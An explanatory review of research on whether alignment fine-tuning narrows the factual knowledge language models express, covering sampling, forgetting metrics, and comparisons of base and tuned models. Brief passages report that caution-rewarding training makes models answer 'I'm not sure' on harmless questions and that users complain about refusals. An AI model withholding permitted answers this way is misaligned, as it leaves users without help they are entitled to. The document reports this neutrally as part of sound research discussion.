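# Does alignment fine-tuning reduce the breadth of knowledge a language model can express?

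## What is alignment fine-tuning, and what would it mean for it to narrow a model's knowledge?

Alignment fine-tuning is the training that turns a language model from a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, answers honestly and avoids harm. It comes after pretraining, the far longer stage in which the model picks up most of its information about language and the world. A *base model* has only been pretrained. An *aligned model*, the kind behind almost every public chatbot, is a base model that developers have fine-tuned to follow instructions and to match human preferences or written principles.

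Fine-tuning alters the network that holds a model's knowledge, so it could erase some of that knowledge. Some researchers report that aligned models give fewer facts, or a smaller variety of answers, than the base models they came from. Others reply that the lost variety was mostly noise, or that alignment lets ordinary users get a lot of knowledge that a base model gives only to people who know how to prompt it.

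### Pretraining and the base model

During pretraining, a neural network processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that define it, to raise the probability of the actual next token. Formally, training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). This process encodes facts in the weights because they improve prediction. For example, a network whose weights encode the size of Lake Victoria will predict the end of "The total area of Lake Victoria is 68800 square kilometres" better than one whose weights do not.

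Pretraining therefore produces a probability distribution over continuations, not a list of answers. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) warns against confusing that distribution with samples drawn from it.

A base model also doesn't tend to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation names both George W. Bush and the governor of Florida, then moves on to John McCain, an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, an aligned model built on the same base, gives only Bush's name and dates in office. Hardly anyone would prefer the base model's continuation, even though it contains more facts.

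### Sampling

To produce text, software draws a token from the distribution, appends it to the prompt and repeats. The rule for drawing matters a great deal. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the example question "Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" The answer is Oasis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each name is a single token and a model gives The Stone Roses a probability of 60%, Happy Mondays 30% and Oasis 10%.

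Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so Oasis never appears. Sampling at *temperature* T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. A low temperature gives the most probable tokens a larger share of the probability, and a high temperature makes the probabilities more equal. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches p, and drops the rest.

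| Decoding rule | The Stone Roses | Happy Mondays | Oasis | Chance that Oasis appears in 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% | 99% |
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 88% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 36% |
| Top-p at 0.9 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The weights are the same in every row. Comparing a base model with an aligned one at different sampling settings mixes the effect of alignment with the effect of the settings.

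The last column applies the idea behind *pass@k*, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is right with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave models 21 attempts to find the word for a definition, and calculated how often repeated sampling misses a word the model can produce. A word with a 10% chance per sample will be absent from ten samples 35% of the time and from twenty samples 12% of the time. Even after 21 straight failures, the true chance per sample could be as high as about 14%.

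### What fine-tuning takes in and changes

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with example responses, applying the next-token objective of pretraining to the responses. Each update raises the probability of the example's exact wording and, because probabilities sum to one, lowers the total probability of all other wordings. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later assistants.

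In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rank several responses to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the responses they preferred. The language model then writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, which had no human labels. Developers commonly add a penalty on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, to keep the model near its starting point.

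*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) also uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses, but trains the language model on them directly, without a reward model or new responses generated during training. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. The formula for this update has side effects, which are discussed later.

These stages use little data compared with pretraining. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model trained on 7.1 trillion tokens in pretraining, then on about 2.9 million SFT examples, 150,000 DPO pairs and 29,800 reinforcement learning prompts. For another open model, SmolLM3, figures in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) put the post-training data at about a third of one per cent of the tokens used before it. That is too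 little to teach a model much of the world's factual detail, but it might still disturb what the model already encodes, since a few updates in the wrong place could do damage. Lin points out that SFT and RLHF change the weights that carry the knowledge, rather than adding a detachable filter on top of them.

*Post-training* covers everything after pretraining. For current models, it includes alignment as well as reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other tasks with checkable answers. Nearly every comparison between a base model and the released product therefore reflects the combined effect of all this training, not just alignment.

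### Two kinds of breadth

"Breadth of knowledge" can mean how many different facts a model gives across many questions, or how many valid answers it gives to one open question. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (Khalil and Mourad, 2026) uses a task that contains both. A lake's area has one right value, so breadth there means giving the correct area for many lakes. An award may have several hundred winners, and breadth then means naming many of them.

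For single-answer questions, Khalil and Mourad measure the share of questions whose correct answer appears at least once among the samples. They call this the ceiling, and it is the same measure as pass@k. For an open-ended question, the natural measure is the number of distinct correct answers in k samples or in one long list. Wrong answers do not count, so a model that gives more varied answers does not necessarily express broader knowledge.

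A model can narrow in one sense and not the other. Suppose an aligned model, asked to name a Nobel laureate, always says Marie Curie. It has lost nearly all its variety on that question, yet it may still correctly answer questions about any other laureate by name. The two senses can also interact, because a model with less variety may produce fewer facts over repeated samples even if its average accuracy is unchanged. Imagine a base model that gets each of two questions right half the time, and an aligned version that always gets one right and the other wrong. Both average 50% on single answers, but over ten samples per question the base model almost certainly produces both facts, while the aligned model still produces one.

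### Four ways to lose sight of Oasis

Suppose a base model can fill in "Oasis" in a passage about the Boardwalk, but its aligned version does not name the band when a user asks who played their first gig there. This may have happened for at least four reasons.

Fine-tuning may have erased the fact. If so, the weights that linked Oasis to the club have been repurposed, and no hint or rewording will recover the name except by luck. The model would have to be taught the fact again or allowed to look it up. It is more promising to prevent the loss by limiting how much fine-tuning changes the model. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes two ways to do this: freezing part of the network, or self-distillation, which trains the model to stay close to its own earlier outputs.

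Alternatively, the model may retain the fact but no longer produce it in response to a particular prompt. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, deliberately created a case like this. They taught a small model the capitals of invented countries, always in sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y". It completed that sentence correctly for 99.5% of the facts they tested. Given "- Capital of X:" instead, it scored zero, and four times as much training did not help. Another copy had first been trained on *different* capitals in five styles of request. After identical training on the new ones, it answered the list-style prompt correctly 97.7% of the time. The study concerns factual fine-tuning, not alignment, but it shows that a model can hold a fact and still fail to give it in response to an ordinary-looking prompt. In such cases, a user can reword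 the request, perhaps as an unfinished sentence, or a developer can train the model on more varied requests, in which case fine-tuning would make its knowledge easier to retrieve.

Other answers may also outrank the correct one. If Oasis keeps its 10% probability and The Stone Roses keep their 60%, a product that samples at low temperature will give the wrong band nearly every time. In an example from Xia and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times when given a definition of "unilateralism", though it picked the right word from four options in every order they tried. When told that the word began with u, it answered "unilateralism" in all 20 samples. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove the model retrieved the word, because it might have assembled one to fit the letter and the definition. When outranking is the problem, it should help to draw more samples,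 raise the temperature, choose better among candidates, or use preference training that sharpens the distribution less.

A fact the model cannot produce and a fact that ranks below other answers are not always clearly distinct, because the ranking depends on the prompt. The practical test is whether drawing more samples from the same prompt produces the answer, or whether only a different prompt does.

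Finally, developers may have trained the model to withhold the answer. Training that rewards caution can produce "I'm not sure" even on a harmless subject, such as the early career of Oasis, where the base model would have guessed correctly. On sensitive subjects the withholding is deliberate. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights. Its refusals on topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests come partly from the weights and partly from filters in the official app. Independent groups have reduced the refusals by fine-tuning the weights on factual answers. The remedy is a policy decision about whether the model should give the answer, and nothing needs repair where the rule against giving it is a good one.

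An ordinary accuracy score counts facts a model never learned and facts it learned but can't recall as the same error. Calderon and colleagues, whose title likens the first to empty shelves and the second to lost keys, argue that missing facts call for more or better pretraining and unreachable ones for better post-training, so mistaking one for the other wastes effort.

### Availability and accessibility

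Psychologists faced a version of this problem in people sixty years ago. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) analysed the recall of 929 high-school students who had heard lists of words in which each category's name came before its words, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". For the test, half the students received a sheet listing the category names, and the other half received numbered blank lines. The cues helped most on the longest list with one word per category. Students with cues recalled about 35 of its 48 words, and students without them recalled about 16.

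The words that students recalled only with cues must have been in memory. Tulving and Pearlstone called such words *available*, meaning that memory held them, but not *accessible*, meaning that the students could not retrieve them with the cues they had. They also checked for guessing, since a student who sees "weapons" might guess "bomb" by chance. On a 24-word list where the cues gave only a small advantage, lucky guesses could account for about 0.16 of a word, less than a tenth of the advantage.

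The matching terms for language models are *stored knowledge* and *accessible knowledge*. Stored knowledge is information in the weights that some prompt, measurement or brief training could bring out. Accessible knowledge is the part of it that the model produces under ordinary prompting. *Forgetting* is any drop in performance after further training, whatever the cause, and it is *spurious* when the knowledge is still stored.

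The analogy does not hold for a comparison between a base model and its aligned version, because fine-tuning changes the weights. Tulving and Pearlstone could attribute the whole gap in recall between their two groups to access because both groups had heard the same lists in the same conditions, so their memories held the same material when the test began. They insisted on this requirement. The two models don't meet it, so a fact that only the base model gives may have been lost from the aligned one. A faithful version of the 1966 experiment would keep the aligned model fixed and vary only the prompt.

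In another respect, models are easier to test than people. Tulving and Pearlstone gave every student a second test, with cues, but largely set the results aside because the first test might have changed what the students remembered. A model with frozen weights does not change between prompts, so an experimenter can ask it the same question a thousand times from the same starting state.

The 1966 scheme has no good counterpart to trained withholding. Memory researchers describe an active process called inhibition, which, according to *Temporarily Unavailable* (2019), weakens a memory regardless of the cue. A refusal, by contrast, depends on the request and may leave the fact intact.

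### The claim in three forms

The strong form of the claim is that alignment destroys knowledge. Khalil and Mourad come close to saying this. They gave a base model and its instruction-tuned version the same unfinished sentences, found that the tuned version did worse even then, and concluded that it "forgot facts it learned". Later in the paper they write that such facts become extremely rare in the tuned model's output. That is a different claim, because the model can still produce a rare answer. Their probe drew eight to twelve samples, and even twelve samples would miss an answer with a 5% chance per sample more than half the time.

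The weak form holds that alignment makes knowledge harder to access but leaves most of what is stored intact. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) argues for this form. When a base model got a fact right and its SFT version got it wrong, the failure was usually a mismatch of format or length and rarely a clear case of a wrong name, so some of the apparent loss may come from the scoring. The common term *alignment tax*, which Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT's lower scores on several public tests, covers any loss of capability from alignment, so it fits both the strong form and the weak one.

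The opposing view is that alignment makes more knowledge usable. Ouyang and colleagues observed that GPT-3, the base model under InstructGPT, could already summarise code and answer questions about it, but needed more careful prompting. Lambert calls the general idea the elicitation theory, in which the base model sets most of the potential and post-training draws it out. He expects the theory to hold mainly for light post-training, and reinforcement learning now takes a growing share of the computation used to train leading models. Elicitation is also compatible with some loss, since training may bring out one kind of answer by making another kind less likely.

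All three forms could be true of one model, each for different facts, but they are not equally easy to establish. If a prompt reliably brings out "Oasis" without revealing the answer, the fact survived fine-tuning. Even a hundred failed prompts can't show that the fact is gone, because another prompt might work. The strong form therefore needs other evidence, such as measurements inside the network or a test of whether the model relearns the fact any faster than a fact it never learned.

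## Do aligned models score worse on tests of knowledge?

The most direct way to look for lost knowledge is to give a model the same test before and after alignment. The average score usually moves by a few points at most, sometimes up and sometimes down, but individual answers change much more. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues found in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2026) that instruction tuning typically turns a right answer into a wrong one on 7% to 13% of all questions, even after correcting for lucky guesses. The model makes up most or all of that loss by correctly answering questions it previously got wrong.

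### The first alignment tax

After RLHF, InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on four public tests. In two of them, SQuAD and DROP, the model answers questions about a passage in the prompt. In HellaSwag, it chooses the most sensible ending to a short description, and in the fourth test it translates French into English. None of the four requires a model to recall an obscure fact. This drop in scores, the original "alignment tax", was therefore mostly a loss of skill at working with text, and it is weak evidence about stored knowledge.

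Ouyang and colleagues wanted to remove the tax because it gives people a reason to prefer unaligned models. Their remedy was to mix ordinary pretraining text back into the reinforcement learning. The training then maximises

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(x) ]

The first average is over users' prompts x and the model's responses y. The reward model's score is r, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty, which compares the model π with the supervised model π_SFT. The second average is over pretraining text, and γ sets its weight. Setting γ to zero gives plain RLHF, while a positive γ also rewards the model for assigning high probability to the kind of text GPT-3 was trained on.

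The mixture reduced the losses on all the tests. InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Raters liked its responses about as much as before. The main drawback was that training took twice as long with the proportion of pretraining text the team chose.

Raising β, the weight on the KL penalty, is simpler than mixing in pretraining text, but it worked less well. It cut the reward substantially, and the scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered, even when the team measured drift from GPT-3 instead of from the supervised model. A likely reason is that the KL penalty applies only to the prompts used in the reinforcement learning, which were customers' instructions. A model can stay close to its old behaviour on those prompts and still drift on other text, and pretraining text is far more varied.

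InstructGPT also improved on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy whose questions have popular but false answers. It gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

### GPT-4's exam results

A year later, OpenAI made a broader comparison for the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023), testing the base model and the RLHF model on 28 multiple-choice exams, from university entrance tests to wine theory. The prompts included worked examples with explanations, and each model wrote its own explanation before choosing an answer. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed the model's capability.

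The RLHF model did better on 13 exams and worse on 15, and some of the differences were large. Its score fell from 90.0% to 76.7% in microeconomics and rose from 58.3% to 71.7% in chemistry. But most of the exams are short. The microeconomics exam has 30 questions, so the fall amounts to four answers.

The longest exams also rely most on recall. After RLHF, GPT-4's score on 1,080 questions from a self-assessment programme for doctors fell from 77.9% to 74.7%. Chance would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time if the two runs were independent. On three sommelier exams with 979 questions in total, its scores rose by 1.7 to 3.0 points. These changes are small, and RLHF may not have affected GPT-4's knowledge of either subject.

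OpenAI's average gives a 25-question mathematics contest the same weight as the 1,080 medical questions. Going by the question counts in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the RLHF model answered 68 fewer questions correctly than the base model on the exams where it declined and 61 more on the exams where it improved, out of 3,338 questions in all. The average score therefore rose 0.3 points if each exam counts equally, but fell 0.2 points if each question does. Neither change is large enough to matter. But at least 68 questions went from right to wrong, and the number could be higher because gains within an exam would offset further losses.

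Two other features of the comparison limit what it can show about breadth. First, a multiple-choice exam prints the right answer on the page. Such an exam would have missed Qwen2.5-72B's failure to name "unilateralism", for instance, because the model could pick the word from a list. OpenAI left free-response questions out of the comparison because its way of sampling the answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions. (Tests that ask both models to complete an unfinished text avoid that problem, and the next section covers them.)

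Second, the exam score depends only on which letter the model chose. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of academic subjects, OpenAI also examined the probabilities the models gave to the answers. The base model was well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 70% probability, for example, were right about 70% of the time. The RLHF model was much less well calibrated. RLHF had therefore changed the model's distribution over answers considerably, even though its average exam score stayed almost the same.

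### The argument for a negative tax

If alignment makes models more capable, the tax is negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an online essay from the AI safety community, argues that this has already happened with RLHF, since aligned GPT-4 is far more useful than its base model. Every leading lab has adopted RLHF, including some that seem to care little about safety, and the essay argues that they had to in order to compete. The essay also quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper, which reported that alignment training improved the capabilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters.

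One commenter replied that the gains come from the part of RLHF that rewards helpfulness. The commenter expected the model to become even more capable if raters judged only helpfulness, since users already complain about refusals. On this view, training for harmlessness still reduces capability, but training for helpfulness increases it by more. The response in the essay's defense was that refusals account for little of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model.

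Both sides are talking about usefulness, which is different from knowledge. RLHF turned GPT-4 from a text predictor into a popular product but left its average exam score unchanged. The spread of RLHF through the industry is good evidence that people prefer aligned models, but people could prefer a model that had forgotten a tenth of its facts if it answered their questions clearly. The essay makes a good case that alignment makes models more useful, but it offers little evidence on whether aligned models know as much as base models.

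### How a steady average can hide losses

Harmon and colleagues built their method on the point that facts do not substitute for one another. Remembering one US president does not make up for forgetting another, yet an average treats the two as an even trade. They therefore score each question twice, before and after training, and count the two kinds of change separately:

F = (questions right before and wrong after) / N

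BT = (questions wrong before and right after) / N

N is the number of questions, F is forgetting, and BT is *backward transfer*. The last term comes from research on networks that learn tasks in sequence, where it means the effect of new training on older material. The change in average accuracy is BT − F, so an unchanged average shows only that BT and F are equal.

Suppose a model's score on 100 four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%. The model may have lost ten correct answers and gained none, or lost 16 and gained six. At the extreme, it could have lost 30 and gained 20 by correcting all its earlier mistakes. The net fall of ten points is therefore only the minimum for F, the share of questions that went from right to wrong.

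Guessing adds another complication, because a lucky guess before training and an unlucky one afterwards look like forgetting. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among k options. For every k − 1 unlucky guesses there should then be one lucky guess, so a model with accuracy a gets (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions right by luck. In the example, that is 20%/3, or 6.7%, before training. The share of questions that go from right to wrong by chance is

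F_chance = [ (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) ] × (1 − a_after)

which here is 6.7% × 30%, or 2%. Corrected forgetting is F − F_chance, or zero if that is negative. The chance term for backward transfer works out to the same 2%, so the correction lowers both figures equally and leaves the net change alone unless one of them hits zero.

| What happened to the 100 questions | Forgetting, raw | Forgetting, corrected | Backward transfer, raw | Backward transfer, corrected |
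|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lost, none gained | 10% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 lost, 6 gained | 16% | 14% | 6% | 4% |
| 30 lost, 20 gained | 30% | 28% | 20% | 18% |

Harmon and colleagues use the same fall from 80% to 70% as an illustration and give the corrected figure as about 6%. But their formula gives 8%, and it does so only if the model gained nothing.

The correction is probably too small in practice, because it assumes that questions the model guessed correctly before training are no more likely than others to go wrong afterwards. If the model is still guessing after training, it will get three in four of those questions wrong. In the example, 5% of the questions would then go from right to wrong by chance, instead of 2%, and another 5% would go from wrong to right. The middle row of the table would become 11% forgetting and 1% backward transfer. As a check, Harmon and colleagues tried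 a stricter measure that counts only results on which two runs with different random seeds agree. The tests ranked similarly on both measures, which supports comparisons between subjects and models more than the exact percentages.

### Results across model pairs

The study compares nearly 30 pairs of models, each before and after some stage of training, on about 100 tests and sub-tests grouped by subject. Harmon and colleagues gave base models example questions to show the format, and told tuned models to reason step by step and finish with a letter. They ran each test at least three times. They classify forgetting as low below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above 20%.

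The table gives corrected forgetting followed by corrected backward transfer, as percentages of all questions. The first five models are instruction-tuned. QwQ is a reasoning model trained from the same base model as the largest Qwen2.5 Instruct model.

| Model | All subjects | "Culture" | "Knowledge" | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 3B | 8.5 / 10.5 | 11.7 / 7.9 | 6.8 / 13.3 | 7.7 / 18.9 |
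| Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | 8.2 / 11.0 | 16.5 / 5.2 | 15.0 / 7.5 | 4.2 / 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 14B | 8.0 / 8.9 | 14.0 / 5.3 | 23.4 / 5.1 | 6.2 / 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 32B | 6.7 / 8.2 | 15.2 / 3.0 | 15.3 / 7.7 | 4.5 / 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 10.8 / 11.4 | 25.3 / 3.9 | 20.6 / 10.8 | 7.3 / 19.3 |
| QwQ 32B | 5.4 / 10.3 | 15.7 / 2.9 | 13.2 / 9.0 | 1.5 / 22.5 |

All six models gained more correct answers than they lost, so their average scores would each improve slightly, even though the five instruction-tuned models went from right to wrong on between one question in fifteen and one in nine.

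Instruction tuning isn't unusually destructive compared with other training. When Qwen's developers continued pretraining on code, the resulting models lost 6.4% to 8.0%, about as much as the instruction-tuned ones, and gained only 4.2% to 6.2%. Training an instruction-tuned model to reason did little harm when it used little data, with losses of 2.6% to 7.7%. With a lot of data, the results varied widely. INTELLECT-2, a 32B model, lost 1.3%, while a 7B model that Nvidia trained to reason about code lost 17.7%. Based on the literature on forgetting, Harmon and colleagues had expected larger losses. In much of that work, researchers train models on a series of narrow tasks, which is not how developers build assistants.

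#### Size

Larger models forget less overall. In Qwen2.5, forgetting falls from 8.5% at 3B to 6.7% at 32B. The drop is steeper relative to what the base models could answer. After correction for guessing, the 3B base model answered about 50% of the questions correctly and the 32B base model about 72%, so forgetting as a share of those correct answers roughly halves, from 17% to 9%.

Even the 3B Qwen2.5 model scored higher after instruction tuning, so these results show no sign of the 10-billion-parameter threshold that Anthropic reported in 2022. The code-specialised versions of Qwen2.5 scored lower after instruction tuning at every size, including 32B, so the starting model seems to matter more than any fixed number of parameters. An earlier study by Luo and colleagues, which Harmon and colleagues cite, found that forgetting increased with model size between 1B and 7B.

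#### Subject

The losses in culture and knowledge are exceptions to the trend with size, since the 32B Qwen2.5 model forgot more in both groups than the 3B one did. They are weaker evidence that alignment narrows a model's knowledge than the group names suggest. "Culture" consists of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. In one, the model judges whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and in the other it recommends a film. "Knowledge" includes general trivia and facts about the world, but also counting objects and answering questions about short stories. A model could therefore do badly in either group without having forgotten any history or geography.

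The "liberal arts" group, which contains 19 MMLU subjects including world history, law, geography and religion, is a better test of breadth. Qwen2.5 lost right answers on 5.3% to 8.7% of these questions and gained them on 4.6% to 7.2%, for a net change between −1.5 and +0.3 points. Llama 3.1 had a net gain of about two points. In these subjects, the models gained nearly as many correct answers as they lost. Someone who needs a particular fact could still be worse off, and it is hard to predict which facts a model will lose.

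Mathematics shows the largest gains, but part of them may come from the test setup. On MMLU, the base models answered directly while the tuned models first reasoned step by step, which helps a great deal with arithmetic and algebra. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the backward transfer to better elicitation of knowledge the base model already had.

#### Lost answers and lost knowledge

The same problem affects the losses. Harmon and colleagues warn that their measure can reflect a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has. They read some answers by hand and found that a model with extra training on code, when asked who was the president of the US, may reply and then continue into a program, with the answer buried inside it. Such models appeared to forget a great deal when the researchers used a chat-style prompt, and much less when the prompt included examples.

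Among the models trained for reasoning from a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B had the largest loss, with right answers lost on 21.4% of all questions. This was mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes produced random text in several languages. When Harmon and colleagues used a second language model to find the answers in its output, its losses shrank, but the general pattern across models stayed the same. Badly formatted answers therefore explain the outliers better than the ordinary losses of 7% to 13%. Those ordinary losses could still come from a failure to retrieve knowledge that the models retain.

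### Declines that knowledge tests miss

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) argue that looking only for forgotten facts is too narrow. They define forgetting as any systematic change that makes a model less capable, helpful or reliable. Their suite draws on 28 existing benchmarks and groups the results into three categories: what a model can do if prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it carries out instructions. The second category matters most for the breadth of what a model expresses, because it includes how much relevant content the model puts in its answers.

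Thede and colleagues took seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, and trained them further on legal or medical data. All seven were already instruction-tuned, so the study measures the effect of additional fine-tuning, not the difference between base and aligned models. They report each result as a percentage change from the starting model's score, so a fall from 50% to 45% counts as −10%.

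Their main finding is that instruction tuning, here meaning SFT on 60,000 examples, did far more damage than DPO. The two methods used different data at first, so the researchers ran DPO again under matched conditions. The average change was −2.71% for DPO and −12.66% for instruction tuning, which suggests that the data explain little of the difference. Harmon and colleagues found no consistent difference in forgetting between SFT and reinforcement learning. The two results are compatible because Harmon and colleagues' comparison involved reasoning models and scored only whether answers were right, while the average in *CapTrack* also includes style, refusals and the handling of conversations.

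Factual knowledge held up fairly well. Parametric knowledge, as Thede and colleagues define it, fell by 4.3% for Llama and 11.3% for Gemma after instruction tuning on legal data, and was stable for Qwen. But their definition also includes mathematics and programming, which accounted for most of the decline. DPO left parametric knowledge largely intact.

Other abilities suffered more, again with legal data:

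| Ability | Change after instruction tuning |
|---|---|
| Performance in other languages | as much as −29.4% (Llama) |
| Relevant content covered in an answer | −0.9% (Qwen), −14.1% (Llama), −18.5% (Gemma) |
| Length of answers | −3.4% (Qwen), −35.8% (Llama), −39.3% (Gemma) |
| Willingness to attempt requests with missing details | −17.5% (Llama), −54.9% (Gemma) |
| Consistency across several turns of conversation | −10.2% (Gemma), −16.6% (Llama) |

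A standard English benchmark can miss a decline in other languages. After training on legal data, the 80B Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while its performance in other languages dropped by 16.4%. This makes the model less useful to people who use it in those languages, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost facts it could once state in them, because the language tests include school mathematics problems.

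The declines do not seem to be specific to legal data. When Thede and colleagues used the same amount of general-purpose data from Tülu 3 instead, some abilities declined less and others more, with no overall advantage. Larger models also did not reliably lose less ability, contrary to the trend Harmon and colleagues found for instruction tuning.

Shorter answers are not always worse, and Thede and colleagues accept that some of these changes are matters of taste. The fall in coverage is more serious because answers leave out relevant points, but it seems largely reversible. Llama's coverage fell by 14.1% after instruction tuning, then rose after DPO to 4.8% above the starting model's level. Some of the coverage test supplies source documents in the prompt, so not all the missing points were facts the model had to recall from memory. Still, a recovery of that size after a short round of preference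 training suggests that instruction tuning mainly changed how much the model included in its answers and erased little of the knowledge it could draw on.

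## Can a base model recall facts that its aligned version no longer gives?

In some model families, it can. Khalil and Mourad provide the most direct evidence, because they asked for facts without offering answer options and gave the base and tuned models the same unfinished sentences. In one test, they asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, for the areas of 100 places. Its most common answer was right for 88% of them before tuning and for 58% after.

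The tuned model is clearly worse at recalling areas from these prompts. Khalil and Mourad conclude that it has forgotten the areas, but this is much less certain.

### The task and the prompt

The two researchers were competing in a 2026 contest to fill in a knowledge base from a language model's memory. Teams could use any open model with up to 32 billion parameters, but could not fine-tune it or let it look anything up. The 475 test questions ask for the areas of places, seating capacities, the land borders of countries, the stock exchanges where a company's shares trade, the cities where people died, and the winners of awards.

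A number counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference value. The scorer compares the model's set of answers S with the reference set G:

F₁ = 2T / (|S| + |G|)

T is the number of correct answers. A model that names 50 of an award's 100 winners and nobody else scores 100/150, or 0.67. Nearly a fifth of the questions, such as which city a living person died in, have no answer. On those, an empty reply scores 1 and any guess scores 0.

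To choose a model, Khalil and Mourad first ran a quick test they call a knowledge probe. They used several wordings, such as "The area of X is" and "X covers an area of", and drew 8 to 12 samples per question. They then calculated the *ceiling*, which counts a question if any sample is correct, and the *vote*, the share of questions for which the model's most frequent answer is correct. If a model gives one wrong area five times and the right one three times, the question counts toward the ceiling but not the vote.

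| Model | Vote, base | Vote, tuned, same prompt | Vote, tuned, chat | Ceiling, base | Ceiling, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88% | 58% | 59% | 95% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 32% | 37% | 84% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 64% | 64% | 82% | 77% |
| Mistral Nemo | 71% | 66% | 63% | 90% | 87% |

In the two Gemma 3 models, the ceiling falls nearly as much as the vote score, and most of the answers that stopped winning the vote also stopped appearing in the samples at all. In Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Nemo, the ceiling barely changes. Their vote scores fall by five to eight points, but with only 100 questions, that could be chance.

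The table's caption describes the tuned ceiling in the last column as a chat result, but the paper's text treats it as a result from the matched completion prompt. If the caption is right, the ceilings being compared differ in prompt as well as weights, and only the vote comparison keeps the prompt the same. This probably matters little for Gemma 3 27B, whose votes under the two prompts differ by one point.

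### Changing only the weights

Khalil and Mourad entered a more elaborate system in the contest. For questions about area, it shows the model five completed sentences about other places, followed by an unfinished one. It draws between 64 and 256 samples per question, depending on the type of fact, and keeps the answers that recur more often than a set threshold. They refitted this threshold for the other models in the comparison so that the tuned models weren't held to one chosen for a base model.

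They ran this system on all four pairs, changing only the weights. Tuning lowered the recall score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.085 for Gemma 3 27B, 0.085 for Gemma 3 12B, 0.016 for Mistral Nemo and 0.000 for Gemma 2 27B. The base version of Gemma 3 27B scored 0.684, so it lost about an eighth of its score, while Gemma 2 27B, which is the same size and from the same developer, lost nothing. Alignment therefore doesn't reduce recall by a fixed amount. Something about how Google trained Gemma 3 made the difference, but this comparison isn't enough to identify what, because the two base models also differ.

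Khalil and Mourad also built the best chat system they could around the tuned Gemma 3 27B, with worked examples, varied hints on how to approach each question, and a separate yes-or-no check on every candidate answer. It scored 0.568, which is 0.116 below the base model. This larger gap comes from both the weights and the method, and the weights alone account for roughly three-quarters of it.

These scores measure more than recall, because a model can lose points by naming a city of death for someone who is still alive. On award winners, the base system scored 0.338 and the tuned chat system 0.271, but the contest includes only ten awards, so the scores provide little evidence about breadth on open-ended questions.

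### What a missing answer shows

Khalil and Mourad's claim that the tuned model "forgot" facts depends on the fall in the ceiling. To judge it, turn the pass@k formula round. If the correct answer has probability p on each draw, then:

P(answer missing from all n draws) = (1 − p)^n

| Chance per draw | Missing after 8 draws | Missing after 12 draws | Missing after 128 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 28% | 0.0001% |
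| 5% | 66% | 54% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 85% | 78% | 8% |
| 1% | 92% | 89% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 99% | 88% |

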